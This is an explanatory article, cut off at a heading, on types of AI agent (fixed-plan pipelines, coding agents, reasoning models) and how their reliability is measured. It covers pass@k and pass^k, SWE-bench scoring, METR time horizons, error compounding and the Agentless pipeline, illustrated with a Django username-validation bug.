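# Types of AI agent and what makes each one reliable

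## What the main designs are and what reliability means

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. A language model is a program that receives text and generates more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. The tools carry out what the model writes, so the agent can search a company's files, change a flight booking or repair software. Agent designs differ in how they prevent mistakes and how they catch the ones that still happen.

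### One bug, and the parts of an agent

A small real bug is enough to show all the parts. Django is an open-source toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python. It checks each new username against a pattern that should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the check also accepts a name with an invisible line break at the end. The pattern ends in `$`, which in Python matches both at the end of the text and just before a final line break, though most programmers expect only the first. Replacing `$` with `\Z` fixes the bug. The faulty pattern appears in two versions of the check, so a complete fix changes two lines.

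When an agent gets this report, its model receives the text of the report, some instructions and a description of the available tools. Everything the model receives at one time is its context. A tool is an operation that the model can request by writing in an agreed format, such as searching the files for a word, opening a file, replacing a line or running a command. An ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold (or harness), carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. One such round is a step. A complete attempt, from the report to the finished patch (a file listing which lines to remove and add), is a run.

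The scaffold has a large effect on results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) put the same model, Devstral-2, into two scaffolds and ran each combination ten times on 500 real software issues. The model resolved 63.5% of them in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. Small details of the tools matter too. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, report in *Building effective agents* that their model kept making mistakes with file paths after the agent had moved to another folder. The mistakes stopped once they changed the tool to require full paths. A score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together, and it is risky to credit either one alone.

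### Who chooses the next step

The same Anthropic post, from December 2024, drew a distinction that many engineers have since adopted. In a *workflow*, model calls and tools follow paths that programmers wrote in advance. In an *agent*, the model directs its own process and its own use of tools. (This is a narrower sense of "agent" than the usual one, which covers both. Anthropic uses "agentic systems" for the two together.)

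The designs differ in who chooses the next step, which can be the programmers, the model or the user. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding scaffolds, describes examples of all three. In a tool named Aider, the user selects the files, and the model only writes edits to them and cannot open any others. In Agentless, the scaffold calls the model at fixed points, in an order that the programmers set in advance. In nine of the 13, the model selects the tools and controls the search.

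If an Aider user opens the wrong file, Rombaut counts that as the user's mistake. When an agent searches for files itself, finding the right one is part of its job, so it can fail before it writes any code.

**Fixed-plan pipelines** are what Anthropic calls workflows. Programmers set the order of the steps, and the model only fills them in. For the username bug, a first model call might receive the report and a list of files, and return the name of the most likely file. A second call would receive that file and write a patch. An ordinary program would then run the tests. Each call has a narrow task, and programmers can put a check between any two of them. But if the first call names the wrong file, the second will patch the wrong file, unless programmers anticipated the problem and wrote a way to return to the earlier step.

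A **coding agent** writes or edits code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. Given the same report, it might search for the name of the faulty check, open the file, and write a three-line script to confirm that the check accepts a username with a line break. Then it edits the pattern and runs the script again. If it has changed only one of the two patterns, a test of the other still fails, and the error message enters the context for the next step. The loop ends when the model declares the job finished or reaches the scaffold's limit on steps. This design stays on course because the model regularly receives facts it did not generate, such as the output of a command.

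A **reasoning model** is a language model that developers have trained, by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers or acts. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule rates each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Often the score is a verifiable reward, which an automatic check computes, for instance by running tests. Given the username bug, such a model might work through exactly what `$` matches and notice the second pattern before requesting any edits.

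Pipelines and coding agents are ways of arranging control. A reasoning model is a model trained in a particular way, and it can be used in either arrangement. One system can combine all three. For example, a pipeline's first stage might sort incoming bug reports, its second might run a coding agent that uses a reasoning model, and its last might run the tests and ask a human to approve the patch. Prometheus, another of the scaffolds that Rombaut examined, already mixes the two kinds of control. The model picks its tools freely within each stage, while rules in the scaffold determine how it moves from one stage to the next.

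The question "Are coding agents more reliable than reasoning models?" is therefore badly formed. A fair experiment would change either the arrangement or the model and keep the other fixed, but published comparisons often change both.

### Reliability and capability

Reliability means consistent correct behaviour under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, adopts a similar international definition, the ability of an item "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions.

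The definition has to include "correct" because otherwise an agent that fails the same way every time would count as reliable. Researchers differ on whether reliability requires success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines it as reproducible success, so an agent that always fails is not reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) deliberately separates reliability from accuracy, and an agent that never solves the task can get a perfect score for consistency on one of its twelve metrics. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees a "reliability score" should check whether it requires success.

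An agent's reliability depends on the conditions it works under, including the kind of task, the tools, the time limit and even the computer. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between scores on the machine set-ups with the fewest and most resources in one test of coding agents, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Many neighbours on a leaderboard differ by less than that.

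Capability is what an agent can do at all. A pocket calculator can do little, but it does it very reliably. An agent that repairs a hard bug on one run and deletes the wrong file on the next is capable but too unreliable to work unsupervised. Better capability usually means more successes, but the remaining failures may still be unpredictable or very damaging. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) divides reliability into several questions. Does the same task give the same outcome when repeated? Does performance hold up when a request is rephrased or a tool breaks? Is the system right when it is confident? How often does it violate its limits, and with what consequences? An average is a poor answer to the last question, because most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

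### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The success rate is the share of runs that achieve the task. Two further measures describe what happens over repeated runs:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds.
- pass^k (say "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for work such as customer service, where every customer with the same request should get the same correct treatment.

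If a single run at a task succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent of each other, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a set of tasks, one computes these values for each task and then averages them. The order matters, as two imaginary agents show.

Agent A has a 0.8 probability of solving any task on each run. Its probability of solving a task in all five runs (pass^5) is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, and its probability of solving it at least once in five runs (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2^5, which is above 0.999. Agent B always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both measures are 1 for the tasks it solves and 0 for the others, so both average 0.8 over all tasks. The two agents have the same success rate, so a table of success rates alone would not distinguish them.

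The two agents need different treatment. Retrying Agent A helps if an external check can tell a good run from a bad one. An external check is a judgement of the output that does not come from the model call that produced it, such as a test, a proof checker or a human reviewer. Without one, a pass@5 of 0.999 is of little use, because the user has five patches and, unless a majority vote can settle it, no way to pick the right one. Retrying Agent B wastes money. It helps instead to learn which tasks Agent B cannot do and stop giving it those, after which the user can leave it to do the rest unsupervised. Agent A cannot be left unsupervised in this way, because any of its runs may be a bad one.

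*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule behind the example. When the chance of success, p, varies from task to task, pass^k is the average of p^k, which is always at least as large as the average p raised to the power k. The two are equal only if p is the same for every task. By the same reasoning, variation between tasks lowers pass@k. So one cannot calculate either measure from the average success rate alone, though people often try. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a 75% success rate, which makes pass^3 about 42%, and adds that by ten runs pass@k is near 100% and pass^k is near zero. This describes Agent A well, but Agent B would still score 80% on both measures after a thousand runs.

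In practice, researchers don't know p and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For 8 successes in 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them contain no failure, which gives an estimate of 22%. Plugging the observed success rate into the formula instead gives 0.8^5, or 33%, and on average this shortcut overstates pass^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that the same shortcut consistently understates pass@k, and gave the corresponding correction.

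### How SWE-bench scores a patch

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different systems can attempt the same work. The most widely used benchmark for coding agents has been *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the history of 12 popular Python projects, including Django. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept 2,294 as tasks. Each of these had resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one test go from failing to passing.

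For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests that will decide the score. After the agent submits a patch, the benchmark's program restores the original code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs two groups of tests.

The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after a correct repair. For the username bug, such a test would submit a name with a line break at the end and check that Django rejects it. The pass-to-pass tests, also known as regression tests, pass both before and after a correct repair, and they catch damage to code that already worked. One of them might check that Django still accepts an ordinary name. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests. A patch must pass every test in both groups. It scores zero if it fixes the bug but breaks something else, if it does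 nothing, or if it cannot be applied.

The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers remove faulty problems and published a cleaner set of 500, SWE-bench Verified. The best scores passed 80% within about a year and a half, and OpenAI then abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. At least 59.4% of these had flaws serious enough to make correct patches fail. Rejecting a correct answer is called a false reject, and accepting a wrong one is called a false accept.

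The audit also found that models had memorised some answers, including the fix for the username bug. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the two-line fix when given only the task's identification number. A model that can do this may pass the tests without working out the solution. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes as a move towards harder and longer tasks.

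SWE-bench Verified is still useful for seeing where a real agent falls between Agent A and Agent B, because Bjarnason and colleagues ran their agents on it ten times. The table compares their result for Devstral-2, in the better of its two scaffolds, with what the same success rate would imply for each imaginary agent.

| Agent | Success rate | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, as measured | 63.5% | 49.1% | 76.2% |
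| Same rate, every task equally hard (like A) | 63.5% | 10.3% | 99.4% |
| Same rate, each task always or never solved (like B) | 63.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

The measured agent is much closer to B. It solved about half the tasks in all five runs, failed about a quarter in all five, and had mixed results on the remaining 27%. A weaker model in the same study, DeepSWE-preview, had mixed results on 37% of tasks. The flaws that OpenAI found probably make the agent look somewhat more like B than it is, because a test that rejects correct patches makes it fail a task every time, and a memorised fix can make it succeed every time.

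Runs of the same task still vary when engineers switch off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its next token. When Bjarnason and colleagues tried this, small numerical differences in the computers running the model still made runs diverge, often within the first few percent of the text. Most published scores come from a single pass through a benchmark. Across all the set-ups Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the single-pass score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass.

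## How errors add up over a long task

Suppose that a task has s steps, that the agent must get every one right, and that it gets each one right with probability p. If it cannot repair a mistake, its chance of completing the task is

success = p^s

An agent that is right 99% of the time on each step completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. To complete the task 99% of the time, it can make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

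The same formula gives the number of steps an agent can complete half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln p. At 99% accuracy per step this is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. The improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to warn that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

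The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is necessary and that the agent never recovers from an error. Real agents violate all three assumptions, usually in ways that make them succeed more often than the formula predicts. Errors may cluster. If one run in 100 goes wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect, the average error rate is 1% per step but the success rate is 99%. Many steps are also unnecessary. A coding agent that opens three irrelevant files before the right one only wastes some time.

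In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and by another model. They concluded that models had also become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. So the chance of completing a task is often higher than p^s, unless accuracy per step falls as the run gets longer.

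### Adding a check to each step

Now suppose a check follows each step, and the agent retries until the step passes. The agent errs with probability e on each attempt. The check catches a share c of the errors and never rejects a correct step.

An attempt can get through in two ways. It is right, with probability 1 − e, or it is wrong and the check misses it, with probability e(1 − c). Together these add up to 1 − ec. The probability that an accepted step is wrong is therefore

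e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.9, the error rate per step falls to about 0.001. The probability of success over 100 steps rises from 0.37 to about 0.90, and the agent makes only about 1% more attempts.

The position of the check matters. Suppose the agent runs all 100 steps before a single check, which catches 90% of bad runs and sends the agent back to the start. The same formula applies, but e is now the chance that a whole run goes wrong, which is 0.63. About 85% of the accepted runs are right, which isn't much worse, but the agent needs 2.3 full runs on average to get one accepted.

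False rejects lead to more errors as well as more work. If the check also rejects half of all correct steps, the agent needs roughly twice as many attempts. The share of accepted steps that are wrong roughly doubles too, because each extra attempt is another chance for an error to get past the check. The probability of success over 100 steps drops to about 0.82.

The formula's most worrying assumption is that each retry is independent of the previous ones. An agent like Agent B in the previous section always gets the same 1% of steps wrong and the rest right. On a step it cannot do, it will keep submitting wrong answers until the check misses one, which takes ten attempts on average. Its chance of success over 100 steps is therefore 0.37, the same as without the check. A limit on retries, after which the agent stops and asks for help, at least makes a hidden error visible. Voting on each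 step has the same weakness if the voters share a mistake, and a set of tests may miss the same kind of error every time.

### The half-life model and METR's time horizons

Nobody can count the necessary steps in most real tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. According to Barry (2026), METR's note on the impact of modelling assumptions, METR's test suite had about 230 tasks at the time, and each model typically attempted each task eight times. METR fits a curve of success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. These lengths describe how difficult a task is, not how long an agent takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times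 faster than people on tasks they complete.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model for these data. The agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human time, however far into the task it is. (In survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail, this is a constant hazard rate.) It amounts to p^s with minutes in place of steps. Success then halves with every additional stretch of length T50, the 50% horizon:

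success(t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

The task length that an agent completes with probability q is T50 × ln q / ln 0.5, where T50 is its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. That gives 0.32 × T50 for 80% success and about 0.014 × T50 for 99%. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would have an 80% chance of completing a task of nearly four hours and a 99% chance of completing one of about ten minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

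The constant-hazard model came fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original data, but it does much worse for later agents. The table compares measured 80% horizons with those the model implies.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
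| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | 3 h 51 min |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, published before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The mistake had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter and generally lowered their 80% horizons. The corrected data still don't fit the model of how errors add up. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that, in these data, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon for nine of ten frontier models.

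In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts that model's 80% horizon at four hours, based on METR's chart. If the 50% horizon were 16 hours, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be 0.25, and a longer 50% horizon would put the ratio even further below 0.32.

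All these numbers are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The times people take to do the tasks are also noisy. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

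The shape of the fitted curve also matters. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This only added successes, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.1 to nearly 0.25. Much of the misfit therefore comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which neither a constant hazard nor METR's own curve fits well.

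*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, is an update METR published in November 2026. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

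Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

success(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted values of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Under this fit, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

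Data from real work show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so the agents would have succeeded on only 21% of the longer tasks. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents complete tasks of only about 16 minutes 80% of the time, after a generous adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Under a constant hazard, they would complete tasks of about 50 minutes half the time, which is hard to reconcile with their success on nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

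The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts of high reliability. With k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 40 seconds instead of ten minutes. METR's type of curve fits about as well as the Weibull, but Ord reports that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

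The risk may not actually fall during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and the agent survives each hour of them with probability 0.9, while the other half are hard, and the probability is 0.1. The agent then succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds on 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, which averages 41%. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the second hour is far safer than the first, although the hazard is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao proves that, for curves of the kinds fitted to METR's data, no amount of data can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

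Real tasks do differ in this way. According to METR, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. At OpenAI, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

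Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. In the imaginary mixture, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 41%, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks. Under Zhao's assumptions, the two rates are equal whenever the hazard is constant within each task. If the hazard rises during a task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed more often than a single run of a two-hour task does, and if it falls, less often.

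Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no sign of a falling hazard for any model. For all five frontier models in the older data set, pairs succeeded together more often than even a constant hazard would predict. The same pattern appears for most frontier models in the newer data set, but for none of them once Zhao keeps only the tasks that people actually completed under timed conditions. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length. A rising hazard is only one explanation for the pattern, since a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent.

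Splitting a long task into parts and starting a fresh run for each helps if the risk of error rises during a run, but if the risk falls, each fresh start repeats the early stretch, where risk is highest. The evidence that risk falls within a task is weak, so it is a poor reason to avoid splitting.

### A model's own earlier errors

A model's earlier mistakes could raise the risk of new ones during a run. Everything it has written so far is in its context, and a language model tends to continue a text the way it began.

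Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number. At each turn they told it which words to look up, and it had to add their numbers to a running total. Since the model had the plan and the facts it needed, any mistake was one of execution. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even where smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. Every model's accuracy per step fell over successive turns, which contradicts the basic model's assumption that p is fixed.

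To separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at the same later turn. Accuracy fell with a longer history even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further the more errors the history contained. They call the second effect self-conditioning. Larger models still showed it, but reasoning models were largely immune and could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. The models tested were from 2025, so the size of the effect may be different today.

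Self-conditioning does not lower p^s, because when one error ruins the task, only the accuracy after an error-free history counts. It matters for agents that can recover, because the mistake is still in their context while they repair it. It also undermines the check-and-retry formula, which assumes that every attempt has the same error probability e. If the scaffold leaves rejected attempts in the context, e may rise with each retry. Deleting them avoids this but also removes the error message that might have helped the model decide what to change.

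## Fixed-plan pipelines

In a fixed-plan pipeline, programmers decide what each model call receives. An abandoned attempt or an irrelevant file reaches the next call only if the plan includes it. This prevents some of the errors that build up over a long run, if the programmers correctly judged what each call needs.

### The building blocks

For example, a pipeline might answer a shop's customer emails. The first model call sorts each email into refunds, technical problems or general questions (routing). For a refund, the next call extracts the order number and a program looks up the order. If the order doesn't exist, the pipeline stops (a gate). Otherwise, another call uses the result to draft a reply (chained calls). A separate call screens the email for abuse while these steps run (a parallel call). Finally, one call compares the draft with the refund policy and another revises it, for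 at most three rounds (a draft-and-evaluate loop).

| Building block | Input | Output | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained calls | The previous call's output | Material for the next call | The next call treats a mistake as fact |
| Routing | A request | The branch that will handle it | The request fits two branches, or none |
| Parallel calls | Parts of a task, or copies of it | Several outputs for a program to combine | The parts depend on each other, or the outputs conflict |
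| Gate | One stage's output | Pass, retry or stop | False accepts and false rejects |
| Draft and evaluate | A draft and a list of criteria | A revised draft | The evaluator misses the error, or never stops finding small faults |

Routing errors are easy to overlook because the result often looks competent. If a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken and that the app crashes whenever they try to report it, either branch will produce a sensible reply to only one of the two problems. Anthropic recommends routing only where the categories are distinct and the system can sort inputs into them accurately.

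Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) advises engineers to try the whole task with a single agent first, writing the steps into its prompt, and to split the task only if that proves unreliable. It also warns that an evaluator can keep finding minor faults long after quality stops improving, so engineers should set the stopping rule before they start. If an ordinary program can do the check, as a style checker can for code, they should use it instead of a model.

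### What a schema catches and what it misses

Stages fit together more safely if each must produce output in a fixed form. A schema defines that form by listing the required fields and their types. For the refund stage, it might require an eight-digit order number, an amount in pounds and one of five reasons. Before each output reaches the payment system, a program checks it against the schema and rejects it if the amount is given as "about forty". *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes this as turning an ambiguous proposal into either a valid command or a usable error report.

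An amount of £400 can satisfy the schema even when the correct amount is £40. To measure how often such errors occur, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with the correct one. GPT-5.4's output satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and 46.9% of its records were entirely correct. On long meeting transcripts, the best model got 23.7% of values right.

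Real error rates may be lower, because the scoring was strict and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning where they could. "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", and so did correct items in the wrong order. Even so, output that fits the schema would still sometimes be wrong. In one example, a model listed someone as an "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", an error that a schema check would not catch.

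Checks against other data catch some of these errors. A program can confirm that the order belongs to the person who sent the email and that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid. A schema can also cause an error when none of the five permitted reasons applies and the model has to choose one anyway. An "unclear" option that sends the case to a person avoids this.

Declared inputs and outputs can also expose mistakes in the plan. In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a medical procedure that fetches a patient's record only if the risk score is high, although a later step may need the record for every patient. Their system checks that each input will exist on every path, so it catches this mistake before the procedure is used on any patient.

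### Agentless on one bug report

The best-known pipeline for repairing software dates from 2024, when most researchers in the field were building agents. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the agents were necessary. On the username bug described earlier, where Django accepts a name that ends in a line break, their pipeline would work like this:

1. **Find the files.** The model receives the report and the names of the project's folders and files, without their contents, and lists the suspicious ones. A separate search looks for code that resembles the report. The pipeline combines the two lists and keeps three files, which should include the one with the username checks.
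2. **Find the lines.** The model sees a skeleton of the three files, mostly the headers of their classes and functions, and picks the parts worth reading. It then reads those parts in full and names the places to edit. The pipeline repeats this last step four times, which gives four sets of places.
3. **Write patches.** For each set, the model receives the code at those places, with ten lines on either side, and writes ten patches. That makes 40.
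4. **Write a test.** The model writes 40 candidate tests that should reveal the bug, perhaps by submitting a name with a line break. The pipeline runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that don't reveal it, and keeps the most common of the rest.
5. **Filter and choose.** The pipeline runs the project's existing tests on every patch, leaving out any that the model expects a correct repair to change. It keeps the patches that break the fewest tests, and of those, the ones that pass the new test. If none passes, it ignores the new test. A majority vote picks the winner.

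If step 2 names only one of the two faulty patterns, step 3 receives the other only if it lies within ten lines, and every patch from that set may repair only half of the bug. Even if the new test exposes the problem, Agentless cannot return to an earlier step. Rombaut found that its code consists of ten stages, run by independent scripts that pass files to one another on disk, with no feedback between them. *PatchPilot* (2025) criticises Agentless for being unable to revise the suspected cause, the patches or the tests when the candidate patches fail validation.

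Using GPT-4o, Agentless repaired 96 of the 300 issues (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. That was the highest score of any open-source system at the time, though some commercial systems did better, up to 43%. SWE-agent, which let the same model choose its own steps, repaired 18.3% at $2.53 per issue. On SWE-bench Verified, Agentless scored 38.8%.

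Since Xia and colleagues measured most of the stages separately, one can see where the other 204 issues went.

| After this stage | Issues still on course (of 300) | Share kept from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The right files are in the list | 245 | 82% |
| The right classes and functions are in the selection | 175 | 71% |
| The right places are in the four sets, taken together | 169 | 97% |
| At least one of the 40 patches is correct | 126 | 75% |
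| The chosen patch is correct | 96 | 76% |

The counts are approximate, because "right" means the place where the developers made their repair, and some bugs can be fixed elsewhere. But the pipeline had failed to find the right place for over 40% of the issues before it wrote any code. For another 30 issues, it produced a correct fix but did not choose it in the final step.

### What later work made of Agentless

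OpenAI used Agentless to present the coding scores of GPT-4o and o1. By the time of *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), other groups had submitted variants, and a later version of Agentless using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 50.8% on SWE-bench Verified. An agent running the same model scored 49.0%. So following fixed steps seems to have done little harm for a model of late 2024, although the pipeline had 40 patches to choose from.

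*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported the highest score in this line of work, 60.4%, using a model trained specifically to write patches and tests. With one patch and one test per issue, the model scored 48.0%, so much of the result came from running many patches against many tests.

Yang and colleagues used the pipeline to train a model instead of treating it as the finished product. Its stages are short, and tests can score a patch automatically, which makes the stages convenient training tasks for reinforcement learning. After further training on 5,000 recorded agent runs, the same model could work as an agent and scored 48.6% in single attempts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also used a simplified version of Agentless to train and test a model on code repair.

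Agents have since scored much higher on the benchmark. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists 78.8% for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop that leaves nearly every decision to the model, in this case Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The model is much newer than those in the Agentless results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. *XFlow* (2026) keeps the model fixed and adds an enforced procedure to mini-SWE-agent, and the score rises from 77.4% to 79.8%. That 2.4-point gain is about the same size as the differences Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated passes of a single agent, so it may be noise.

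### Where the reliability comes from

A pipeline with one router and three branches has three paths, and engineers can test all of them. An agent that picks one of ten tools at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible sequences, and nobody can test more than a tiny sample. The fixed order also makes failures easier to investigate. The input to every stage is on record, so an engineer can rerun the stage that failed without repeating the rest. (The order is repeatable, but what the model writes at each stage may still vary.)

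Small contexts also help. In Agentless, the model found the right classes and functions for 58.3% of issues when given the skeletons, but only 53.7% when given complete files, and using complete files cost about seven times as much.

Xu and colleagues give the clearest measurement of what a fixed structure adds. One of their procedures sends a patient to complex care if the risk score is high or the patient has recently needed acute care. An agent that reads this rule in a long document may mistake "or" for "and", or may follow the doctor's referral letter instead. Their system converts the document into steps, each of which receives only its declared inputs, and ordinary code applies the "or". Across 488 cases from 11 fields, this system raised the success rate by an average of 28 percentage points compared with giving the agent the document itself.

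Consistency improved even more. In the medical cases, pass^10 was about 72%, compared with 16% for the document. There were only 25 medical cases, so neither figure is precise.

A badly chosen structure can be worse than none, because a fixed plan repeats its designer's mistakes every time it runs. Xu and colleagues also asked a coding agent to turn each document directly into a Python program. On the medical cases, these programs succeeded 8 to 12% of the time, while agents that just read the document succeeded 36 to 48% of the time.

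### Testing one stage at a time

An engineer could test the router in the email pipeline by having people label 200 old emails with the correct branch, running the router on all of them several times and counting the matches. For a gate, the engineer would count false accepts and false rejects separately.

The number of cases limits what such a test can establish. If a stage has error rate e, it gets all n independent cases right with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit for e of roughly 3/n. A router that makes no mistakes on 200 emails could still be wrong 1.5% of the time.

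*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes the program for a workflow once, in advance. Before release, other programs put it through four checks. They scan it for security holes, check its syntax and types, run it on sample inputs and, last, compare its outputs with known answers.

Good scores for individual stages do not guarantee a good pipeline. By the formula p^s, if five stages are each right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time. Tests of individual stages also tend to use clean inputs. The step in Agentless that looks for functions might do very well when it receives the right files, but in the real pipeline those files were missing for 18% of issues.

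A stage's score can even improve while the pipeline gets worse. Xia and colleagues tried pooling the four sets of places to edit. The pool contained the right places for 56% of issues, compared with about 49% for a single set. But patches written from the pool repaired 85 issues, fewer than the 96 repaired by patches written from the separate sets. The pool was longer, and the separate sets gave the model four different views of the problem.

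The tests that Agentless writes have a similar weakness. For 213 of the 300 issues, it produced a test that appeared to reveal the bug. When Xia and colleagues applied the developers' real repair, only 94 of those tests indicated that the bug was gone. Using the tests still raised the number of repaired issues from 81 to 96.

### How pipelines fail

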